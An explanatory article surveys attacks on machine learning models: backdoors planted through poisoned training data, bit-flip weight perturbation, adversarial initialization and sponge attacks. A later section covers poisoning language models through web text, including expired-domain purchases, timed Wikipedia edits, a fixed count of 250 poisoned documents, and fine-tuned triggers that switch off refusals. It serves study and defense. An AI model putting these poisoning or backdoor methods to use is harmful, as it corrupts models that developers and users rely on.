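# Backdoor, Weight-Perturbation, Adversarial-Initialization and Sponge Attacks on Machine Learning Models

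## What the four attacks change in a model

A machine learning model is a function whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, example by example, until the function gives useful answers. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people sabotage such models and how others can stop them.

An attacker can target a machine learning model in at least four ways besides fooling a trained model with one altered input. A backdoor is hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. Weight perturbation deliberately changes the stored weights of a trained model. Adversarial initialization chooses or rearranges the random starting values so that training fails or produces a worse model. Sponge attacks make a model use more energy or time than it should.

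An evasion attack alters an input so that an unchanged model gives a wrong answer. Backdoor, weight-perturbation and adversarial-initialization attacks change the model itself. A sponge attack, which can also be delivered through an input, aims to increase the energy or time the model needs to answer.

The grouping goes back to the overview of the field that opens an interview study by Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. The overview's main list has backdooring (together with other poisoning of training data), evasion, membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data), model stealing and weight perturbations. A second list of more recent ideas has adversarial initialization, sponge attacks, reprogramming a model for another task and deducing its architecture from its answers. The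 four are a selection from these lists and are not equally well known. Bieringer and colleagues included adversarial initialization in their questionnaire as a sanity check because they expected few people to recognize the term.

### From random weights to a trained network

It is easier to see where each attack bites by following one small network through its life. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, use one with two layers that fits on a single line:

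y = ReLU(B ReLU(Ax + a) + b)

The input x is a list of n numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, scaled to between 0 and 1. A is a table of weights with m rows, one for each artificial neuron, and n columns. Each neuron multiplies every input number by the weight in the matching column, sums the products and adds its bias, an offset from the list a. Then ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), sets negative results to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The second layer does the same with a table B of ℓ rows and m columns and a list of biases b. In a classifier, the ℓ numbers in y are scores for ℓ possible answers, and the answer with the highest score is the prediction.

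With inputs x = (0.5, 1.0) and biases of zero, a neuron with weights (0.4, −0.6) computes 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which ReLU turns into 0. A neuron with weights (0.2, 0.3) computes 0.4, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If an output neuron gives these two results weights of 0.7 and 0.5, its score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The weight of 0.7 has no effect because it multiplies a zero. Zeros like this one affect learning and, later, how much computation the model uses.

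Before training, A and B hold random numbers. Grosse and colleagues describe the usual practice as drawing these numbers from a bell curve centered on zero, with a spread that suits the network, and setting the biases to a constant. People think about the spread but typically not about the order of the numbers, which adversarial initialization can exploit. An attacker can rearrange the numbers so that ReLU silences a large share of the neurons, without changing the numbers' average or spread.

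Why that hurts depends on how training works. Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a classifier the common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label, so a network that gives the right label 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of about 2.3. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope,

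w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program computes the slopes on a small batch of examples, takes the step and goes on to the next batch, many thousands of times over.

For a weight in A, the slope is a product, and one of its factors is zero whenever ReLU has cut that neuron off. In the example above, the weights 0.4 and −0.6 learn nothing from this input. A neuron that ReLU cuts off on every input gets no updates from the data at all. A network full of such neurons has less capacity than its owner paid for, so it ends up less accurate or takes longer to train. (Some older kinds of model are immune. The training problem of a support vector machine is convex, roughly a bowl with one lowest value, and Bieringer and colleagues point out that its solution does not depend on where training starts.)

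Backdoors usually enter one step later, through the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss on whatever examples it is given, so if an attacker adds images that contain a small pattern and assigns each the label the attacker wants, the weights shift to fit those examples along with the rest. If the other data are sound, the trained network can still classify ordinary inputs correctly, and an owner who tests it only on such inputs has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

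### The weights as stored numbers

After training, the weights are numbers in a file and, while the model runs, in a computer's memory. Training usually works with 32-bit floating-point numbers, a format that can hold both tiny and enormous values. To run a network cheaply, engineers often convert its weights to 8-bit integers, which they call quantization. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, put the saving at a factor of 4 in memory and 16 in the computation for matrix multiplication. The conversion picks a step size s for a layer, divides each weight by s, rounds to the nearest integer and clips whatever falls outside the range of 8 bits:

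w_int = clamp(round(w / s), −128, 127)

When the network runs, the hardware multiplies by s to recover the approximate weight. Rounding shifts a weight by at most half a step, and networks mostly tolerate that.

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, choose s so that the largest weight of the layer lands on 127. If that weight is 0.635, the step is 0.005, and a weight of 0.015 becomes the integer 3. Memory holds the integer in two's complement, the standard binary code for signed whole numbers, in which the first of the eight bits counts negatively:

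w_int = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀

In this code, 3 is 00000011. Changing the last bit turns the integer into 2 and lowers the weight from 0.015 to 0.010, which hardly matters. Changing the first bit turns the integer into −125 and the weight into −0.625, nearly as far below zero as the layer's largest weight is above it. Accidental bit errors can have the same effect. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024), a study of how bit errors affect image-labeling networks, describes this jump from very small to very large as the main drawback of the format.

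Weight perturbation changes a model's stored weights after all training and testing is over. Rakin and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each stored bit and look for the few flips that raise the loss most, whereas training uses the gradient to lower the loss. *BARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI hardware, still assumes this kind of attack, in which an adversary flips bits in the stored weights of a deployed network, one at a time, in clusters, or in bursts across neighboring memory locations.

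### Why some inputs cost more than others

Running the two-layer network takes mn multiplications for the first layer and ℓm for the second, each followed by an addition. According to Nagel and colleagues, these operations and data transfers to and from memory use most of the energy. On plain hardware, the number of operations is the same for every input, so a sponge attack would have nothing to exploit.

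Some chips and networks, however, can skip part of the computation, and *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) surveys how attacks exploit this. Some accelerator chips skip multiplications by zero, and ReLU produces many zeros. If the activation sparsity, the share of intermediate values that are zero, is p after the first layer of the example network, such a chip needs only (1 − p)ℓm multiplications for the second layer. Other networks have early exits, side branches where computation stops if the network's confidence is high enough. An input that produces few zeros, or that keeps confidence too low at every exit, requires more computation than an average input of the same size.

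An attack on sparsity can at worst make the chip do all the work it would otherwise have skipped. With p = 0.6, the second layer could require at most 2.5 times as much work. The attack has no effect on a chip that doesn't skip any work.

Language models have a much higher ceiling because the length of their answers varies. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the computation again. This repeats until the model emits an end-of-sequence token, which stops generation, or the software reaches a limit set by its operator.

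Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, measured how prompt and answer length affect energy use on a single A100, a data-center graphics processor. With the answer fixed at 256 tokens, lengthening the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens left energy use almost unchanged at about 440 joules. With the prompt fixed, energy use rose almost linearly with the length of the answer, by about 1.72 joules per token. The answer uses most of the energy because the model reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass but needs a separate pass for each token it writes. Reading the prompt can still take more time than writing the answer, as it did for one model writing 128-token answers once the prompt passed roughly 2,000 tokens.

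The straight line probably flatters long answers. Each new token has to look back at everything before it, so according to the energy model in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), the number of look-backs for a prompt of T_in tokens and an answer of T_out tokens is

T_out · T_in + T_out(T_out − 1)/2

With a prompt of 100 tokens, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens of output multiplies the number of look-backs by about 3.7. Total energy use rises by less, because look-backs account for only part of it. *Towards Green AI* (2026), a study of code-writing models, found that for two models of about 7 billion parameters, the last token used around 20% more energy than the first when answers could run to 2,000 tokens. Anyone who can make a model keep writing can increase its energy use until it reaches some outside limit.

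### The attacks side by side

| Attack | What the attacker alters | When | Access needed | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Training examples, often with their labels | Before or during training; the trigger comes later, in use | Part of the training data, plus a way to put the trigger into an input | Correctness, on triggered inputs |
| Weight perturbation | Stored weights, down to single bits | After training | A way to change the model's file or memory; usually knowledge of the weights | Correctness, on all inputs or on chosen ones |
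| Adversarial initialization | Values or order of the initial weights | Before the first training step | The code that sets the initial weights | Correctness, through lower accuracy; also training time |
| Sponge attack | An input, or the training process | In use, or during training | Queries to the model, or a part in its training | Availability, through energy and delay |

The last column separates integrity violations from availability breakdowns, an old distinction in computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an integrity violation as interference that makes a system perform against its purpose and give the predictions an adversary wants. It defines an availability breakdown as interference with other people's timely and reliable access to the system. Backdoors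 are a clear case of an integrity violation, and sponge attacks are a clear case of an availability breakdown. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), on sponge attacks against networks that compute with pulses, describes the original sponge examples as inputs that maximize resource use without changing the predicted class.

The distinction is hard to apply to a model so damaged that all its answers are useless. The table uses the word "correctness", but such a model is also unavailable to its users in every practical sense. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on a model's parameters under both headings, which seems right.

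The access column also needs care, because being able to read something is different from being able to change it, and several of these attacks need both. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and internals, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Flipping the right bit requires a way to alter the memory and, in the method of Rakin and colleagues, the model's gradients. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) is about attackers who do without the gradients. For sponge examples, the access needed depends on the search method. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) distinguishes an evolutionary search, which works with no knowledge of the model, from a gradient-based search, which needs full access. Adversarial initialization has no entry of its own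 in the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues. It fits best under what they call source code control, and their example of that is the random number generator.

*Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) classifies attacks differently, as backdoors, weight attacks and adversarial examples (the altered inputs used in evasion). Its definition requires that a model's predictions disagree with a human's, which a sponge example need not cause. The survey also divides a model's life into five stages: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference. A companion survey, *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023), describes what a defender can work with at each stage: the data and the architecture before training, a finished model and perhaps a small clean dataset after it, and only the incoming inputs once the model is in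 use. Someone who downloads a finished model may have no way to check the data or the starting weights behind it.

None of these schemes fully separates the attacks. A changed weight can carry a backdoor, as Bieringer and colleagues noted, but it can also cause a slowdown. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) made ten language models of 1.5 to 16 billion parameters generate text endlessly by flipping one to four bits, chosen to suppress the end-of-sequence token. This is a sponge attack carried out by weight perturbation. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) produced a sponge effect through training, where an attacker who controls a few of the model's updates can increase the computation needed for every later input.

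*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of slowdown attacks, handles such hybrids by separating an attack's route from the resource it exhausts. The route determines which defenses can detect the attack, and the resource determines what can contain the damage. An input filter doesn't help when the fault is in the weights. A token limit that the operator enforces outside the model will stop a model that never emits its end-of-sequence token, whether the cause was a strange prompt, a poisoned dataset or a flipped bit.

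## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the same set of weights to give correct answers on ordinary inputs and the attacker's answer on triggered ones. Both aims fit into a single training objective. Let T(x) be the input x with the trigger added, t the label the attacker wants (the target label), and L the loss. The attacker looks for weights θ that make this sum small:

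(1 − r) · [average of L(f_θ(x), y) over clean examples] + r · [average of L(f_θ(T(x)), t) over triggered examples]

If r is the poisoning rate, this sum is the average loss over the whole poisoned training set. The owner's training run lowers that average anyway, so the attacker doesn't need to change the training code.

Researchers score the result using clean accuracy for the first term and attack success rate for the second. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) defines the attack success rate as the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label, excluding inputs that already belong to that label, because classifying them correctly would count as a success.

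### A weight that no clean example uses

A linear spam filter is enough to show why the two terms need not conflict. Suppose it scores each email as

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

and lets the email through if the score is positive. Here x₁ is the number of suspicious links, x₂ is 1 if the sender is known, and x₃ is 1 if the email contains some odd character that no normal email contains. Let w₁ be −2 and w₂ be 3. An email with one suspicious link from an unknown sender scores −2, so the filter blocks it. If w₃ is 5, the same email with the odd character scores 3 and gets through.

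x₃ is always zero in clean emails, so w₃ has no effect on their scores. It could be 0, 5 or −500 without changing any clean prediction, so testing the model on a million clean emails would reveal nothing about w₃.

Training has the same blind spot. With the usual logarithmic loss, the slope for w₃ on an email labeled "legitimate" is −(1 − p)·x₃, where p is the probability that the filter gives to that label. Clean emails contribute a slope of exactly zero. A spam email with the odd character and a false "legitimate" label contributes a negative slope, so gradient descent raises w₃ until p is close to 1. The poisoned emails also tug at w₁ and w₂, but the clean emails pull those two back, and nothing pulls back w₃. (A penalty on large weights, which is common in practice, would hold it down somewhat.)

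Since no clean example counteracts the backdoor, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove this for linear classifiers whose clean data occupy only s of the d available dimensions. The number of poisoned examples sufficient for the attack depends on the complexity of the classifier and the success rate the attacker wants. It doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so the poisoning rate can be vanishingly small. The attacker doesn't need to know which dimensions are unused, because a random direction works as a trigger with probability 1 − δ if d is at least of the order of s·log(s/δ)/γ², where γ is the distance between the data and the decision boundary.

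These proofs assume a learner that accepts any classifier with the fewest training errors. Manoj and Blum also describe a learner that is harder to backdoor because it keeps the weights small and requires a wide margin around the decision boundary. If the trigger is smaller than that margin, no allowed classifier can fit a sufficiently poisoned training set perfectly, and the remaining training error is a warning sign of poisoning.

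### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the study that made backdoors a research topic, describes a stronger attacker than the spammer. A customer pays someone else to train a network or downloads a pretrained one. The customer fixes the architecture and tests the finished network on her own images, and the attacker may do anything during training as long as the network passes that test. In their experiments, Gu and colleagues mostly poisoned only the data, though some runs also needed a different step size or batch size.

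They began with handwritten digits and a small convolutional network, which slides small filters of weights across the image. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner of the image, and they had checked that this corner was dark in every clean image. The trigger plays the same role as the odd character in the spam example. They added the trigger to copies of some training images, gave the copies false labels, and retrained the network with them included.

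With the single-pixel trigger, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label. A harder attack trained the network to label every triggered digit as the next digit up, so it still had to recognize the digit before giving the wrong answer. It did so for more than 99% of triggered images, and its error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without poisoned data. Some filters in its first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

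Gu and colleagues found that poisoning 10% of the training set was enough to plant a backdoor, but far less can work. When Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small color training photos in ten classes, it was very effective with 75 poisoned images (0.15%).

The traffic-sign experiment used 8,612 photos of US signs and a larger network that detects signs and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The triggers were three stickers about the size of a sticky note. Depending on the sticker, the network classified 90.3%, 93.7% or 94.2% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also put a real sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

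The backdoored networks averaged 87.1% to 90.2% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for the honest network, and the paper concludes that they would pass validation. The averages support this, but in the network backdoored with one of the stickers, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class separately could have noticed.

Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. They found no first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger this time, perhaps because signs appear at many sizes and angles.

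In transfer learning, people often keep a pretrained network's convolutional layers and retrain only the final layers on a new task. Gu and colleagues did this with clean photos of Swedish signs in five classes. The trigger neurons still fired because they were in the convolutional layers.

| Network retrained on Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
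| From an honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From a backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| From a backdoored US network, trigger neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

So the backdoor survived in a weaker form. The retrained network made more mistakes when the trigger was present, but the attacker no longer chose which mistakes. The often-quoted 25% drop in accuracy in the abstract comes from the amplified version, in which Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into the trigger neurons. That version also did worse on clean signs than the network without a backdoor.

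### What later designs relaxed

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) considered an attacker who does not control training. This attacker can only add a few images to the training set of a face-recognition system, without knowing the model or the other images. They also made the trigger faint by blending a pattern into the whole picture.

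A formula in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) covers both this design and the BadNets sticker:

x̃ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + (1 − α)(x ⊙ m) + α(p ⊙ m)

Here p is the trigger image, m is a mask that is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The trigger replaces a patch of the image when α = 1 and the mask covers a small area, and it blends faintly into the whole image when the mask is all ones and α is small.

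The attacker can use a small α for the training images, which people might inspect, and a larger one at test time. Chen and colleagues blended random noise into 115 training images at α = 0.2, which is hard to see. The attack then succeeded on 1.83% of test images at α = 0.1, 53.74% at 0.2 and 97.43% at 0.5. The linear filter would behave the same way if x₃ could exceed 1, because a larger x₃ would push more inputs over the boundary.

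The dataset had around 600,000 images, so 115 is a poisoning rate of about 0.02%. That number flatters the attack a little. The images show 1,283 people, or roughly 470 each, so 115 additions would make up about a fifth of an average target's pictures. (Counting images per person wouldn't have exposed it, because the counts were very uneven to begin with.)

Chen and colleagues also tested glasses as triggers on real people. Five friends wore the same sunglasses in front of a camera, and the training set included photos of four of them while the fifth played the attacker. Forty poisoned images gave a 100% success rate for two of the five, but even 200 did not for the other three. Physical triggers are harder to use because they look different each time. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) showed that a fixed trigger becomes unreliable when its appearance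 or position at test time differs from training.

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) considered an attacker who has a finished model but none of its training data. They first tried training the model further on outside faces with a trigger added. For people the model had already been trained to recognize, only 36% of triggered photos produced the target label, because the old associations outweighed the new one. An arbitrary logo was also a poor trigger, since it affected many neurons slightly and none strongly.

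So they derived the trigger from the model itself. They picked an internal neuron that a small region of the image could influence, then used gradient descent on the pixels of that region, with the weights held fixed, to raise the neuron's value as high as possible. In one face-recognition example, the value rose from 0 to 107. Next they reconstructed a substitute training image for every person the model could recognize, again by gradient descent on pixels, starting from an average face. Finally they retrained the later layers on two versions of each substitute image, one with its correct label and one with the trigger added and the target label. The abstract gives the time as minutes to hours, but for the face model the three steps took a total of about three and a half days on a laptop, nearly all of it spent reconstructing images.

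All these attacks rely on false labels, which are easy to spot. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, which were plainly mislabeled.

The attack barely works if the attacker puts the trigger only on images that really belong to the target class. Even with a quarter of the class poisoned, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The model can still use the wings to classify a bird image that carries the trigger, so training does little to link the trigger to the label.

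Turner and colleagues therefore made the poisoned images harder to classify. One method used an image generator to move each image part of the way toward another class. The other added a small distortion chosen to raise the loss of a separate model:

x_adv = the x′ within distance ε of x that maximizes L(x′, y)

The resulting image still looks like a bird to a person, but its usual features mislead the network during training, so the trigger becomes the easiest way to predict the right label. The training loss on the poisoned images supports this explanation, since it was low with the trigger and stayed high without it. When every image of the target class was poisoned, the model relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent.

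Keeping the labels correct makes the attack less reliable, though. When *HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper on defenses, repeated the image-generator version with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 61% on small pictures of clothing.

The triggers were still visible to anyone who looked closely. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) replaced the added pattern with a slight, smooth warp of the whole image, which only moves existing pixels. Nguyen and Tran told 40 people how each of several attacks worked, then asked them to sort 25 genuine and 25 triggered traffic signs. Participants mistook 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine ones, compared with at most 8.7% for older triggers and the 50% expected from random guessing.

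Nguyen and Tran's first networks learned pixel-level artifacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, which made the backdoor easy to detect. They fixed this by applying other, random warps to a further 20% of the training images and labeling them correctly, so that only one particular warp predicted the target. The trigger also still worked when images were shown on a screen and photographed with a phone, with a success rate of 96% on 50 images. But they assume the attacker runs the whole training process, as in BadNets, so this invisible trigger requires more access.

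| Design | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy (honest model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, digits shifted by one | 10% was enough | 99.4% | 99.5% (99.5%) |
| Chen and colleagues, faint noise on faces | about 0.02% (115 images) | 97.4% | 97.8% (97.8%) |
| Liu and colleagues, face recognition | none in the usual sense; half of the retraining images carry the trigger | 95.5% | 72.8% (75.4%) |
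| Turner and colleagues, distorted images with correct labels | 0.15% (75 images) | above 50% for half of the target classes | 87% (no apparent change) |
| Nguyen and Tran, warped CIFAR-10 images | 10%, plus 20% with random warps | 99.6% | 94.2% |

The rows cover different tasks and attackers with different powers, so they are not a ranking of the designs. With 300 poisoned images, Turner and colleagues did much better than their row suggests. They trained on a barely visible trigger and used the full one at test time. In every case where the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the full one worked nearly every time.

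### Spare capacity

Deep networks aren't linear, and no single weight in them does what w₃ does. Manoj and Blum generalize the idea with a quantity they call memorization capacity, which counts separate sets of inputs that never occur in the real data. It is the largest number of such sets to which a given type of model can assign every combination of labels, one label per set, while still classifying all real data correctly.

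They prove that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the attacker's allowed triggers can produce, and that no attack can meet their definition of success if it is zero. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. For linear classifiers with unused dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s, which is 3 − 2 = 1 for the spam filter.

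The capacity can be zero. Suppose the model is a flat boundary through a fixed point and the real data fill every part of a solid region around that point. Tilting the boundary to plant a backdoor would then relabel some real data. But full coverage doesn't guarantee zero capacity if the model is more flexible than the task requires. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label switches s times across that range, and the model can switch up to d times. Each pair of spare switches can relabel an interval too narrow to matter on real data, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down.

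The theorem covers two-class problems that some model of the given type can solve perfectly, and it doesn't give a number for a real image network. But experimental evidence suggests that such networks keep the two behaviors separate in much the same way. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, put a small colored square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabeled them, and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. Networks whose half contained more poisoned images gave triggered images the target label more firmly, while their output on clean images didn't change. In one experiment with 5% of the images poisoned, extra poisoned images made no difference, because even half of the data contained more than the attack needed.

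### When the trigger is a genuine feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that looking for whatever doesn't belong in the data can't work in general as a defense, although the spam example suggests it because the trigger there never occurs in clean data. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, so "contains the trigger" is a feature just as "contains cat ears" is. A network learns to rely on the trigger the same way it learns to rely on any other feature.

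Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, and left the labels alone. Networks trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" for other pictures in which a person or object wore a hat. Every poisoned image was at least somewhat plausible and correctly labeled. Sometimes a trigger works without an attacker having poisoned the data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photo can make an ordinary network label it "tennis ball", and earlier work found that deer antlers do the same for "deer" in CIFAR-10.

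They conclude that any method for detecting poisoned images has to assume something about the clean data or the attack, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. This seems right for methods that examine only the contents of a dataset, but it applies less to methods that consider where the data came from. A record of who supplied each image could separate an attacker's hats from innocent ones even if no analysis of the pixels could.

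A natural-looking trigger is harder to hide from clean tests than an unused feature. If real inputs sometimes contain hats, the backdoor will sometimes fire by accident, and a test set with enough dogs in hats would reveal it. The attacker has to choose between a trigger that clean tests can never reveal and one that looks natural in the data.

Attackers have moved toward the second option. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Isolate Trigger* that earlier defenses mostly look for a single, small trigger that is separate from the object in the picture, but that a backdoor needs none of these properties. Two newer designs, CASSOCK and HCB, let the trigger overlap with the object's own features, such as the parts of a face. Sun and colleagues report that this overlap defeats existing defenses, and that one well-known method for reconstructing the trigger from a face-recognition network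 tends to produce a face instead.

The older designs still work on undefended networks, but they are now more likely to be detected. Sun and colleagues include BadNets among the six attacks they test against, and *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* uses patches and blends for its attacks, both of which date from 2017. Sun and colleagues report that their defense, which tries to separate the trigger from the features it overlaps, caught all six attacks on digits, traffic signs and faces, including CASSOCK and HCB.

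## Poisoning language models through their training text

The attacks above used labeled images that someone had assembled into a dataset. Language models learn mostly from unlabeled text, and there is too much of it for anyone to read in full.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens, most of them from the public web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate example answers to requests (instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one (preference training). Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. An attacker can target any of these stages. The attack objective has the same two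 terms as for images. The trigger is usually a word or phrase, and the planted behavior can be a wrong answer, a harmful answer or an answer that never ends.

### Getting hostile text into a dataset

Researchers studying poisoning long assumed that an attacker could change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways an attacker could do so.

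Publishers of large image collections often release only a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures for themselves. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and whoever buys one of these domains controls what later users download from it. At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of captioned images. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. When researchers replaced only 1,000 images in a private copy and trained a model on it, the model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases.

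An attacker can poison a language model's training text by editing Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot software visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before the visit. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but the edit stays in the snapshot after they remove it from the site.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used expired domains to poison a dataset. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six adopted checksums, which let downloaders detect changed files. For snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, they proposed capturing pages in a random order or adding a delay that gives moderators time to revert malicious edits.

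### A fixed number of documents

Earlier pretraining experiments poisoned a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the corpus grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the most from a given amount of compute. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

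The behavior they planted was gibberish. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. (The team chose this behavior partly because it shows up in a raw pretrained model, which doesn't yet refuse anything.)

To measure success, they had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results:

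perplexity = exp(average of −log p over all tokens)

Here p is the probability a language model assigns to each token. If every token had a probability of 1/20, perplexity would be 20. Random tokens make it far higher. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

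The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the size of the corpus as it grows, and shows how many such documents an attacker would need to make up 0.1% of the corpus.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 poisoned documents | Documents for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
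| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The same 250 documents worked on both the smallest and largest models, even though the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, the volume of clean text would protect large models, since 155,000 documents is more than 600 times the number that sufficed. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because a bigger corpus offers more places to plant text while the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same. For comparison, they cite an estimate that well-timed Wikipedia edits could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus.

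As in the spam filter, the reason may be that clean examples barely change the weights that respond to the trigger. The number of training steps that include poison may matter too. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total to succeed. They ran this test on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained to switch from English to German after the trigger. In the same setup, they varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples.

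It did so in fine-tuning as well. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. A hundred times more clean data made little difference. Their fitted formula for β poisoned examples in a dataset of n is

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, if n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, three or four extra poisoned examples are enough to keep the success rate the same. The formula came from an automated search over simple expressions, and the team cautions that other formulas could fit about as well. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. There, the language switch passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes tested, from 1,000 to 100,000.

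A count is the right measure for these backdoors, but not for every kind of poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger shares of the pretraining text with no trigger and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

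Both C and a changed with model size and training time. For this kind of damage, dilution does help the defender.

Producing gibberish is also one of the simplest behaviors an attacker could want. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading systems. The team put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, so the experiment did not test whether they would have survived the filters that developers apply to web text.

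### From a web page to the training set

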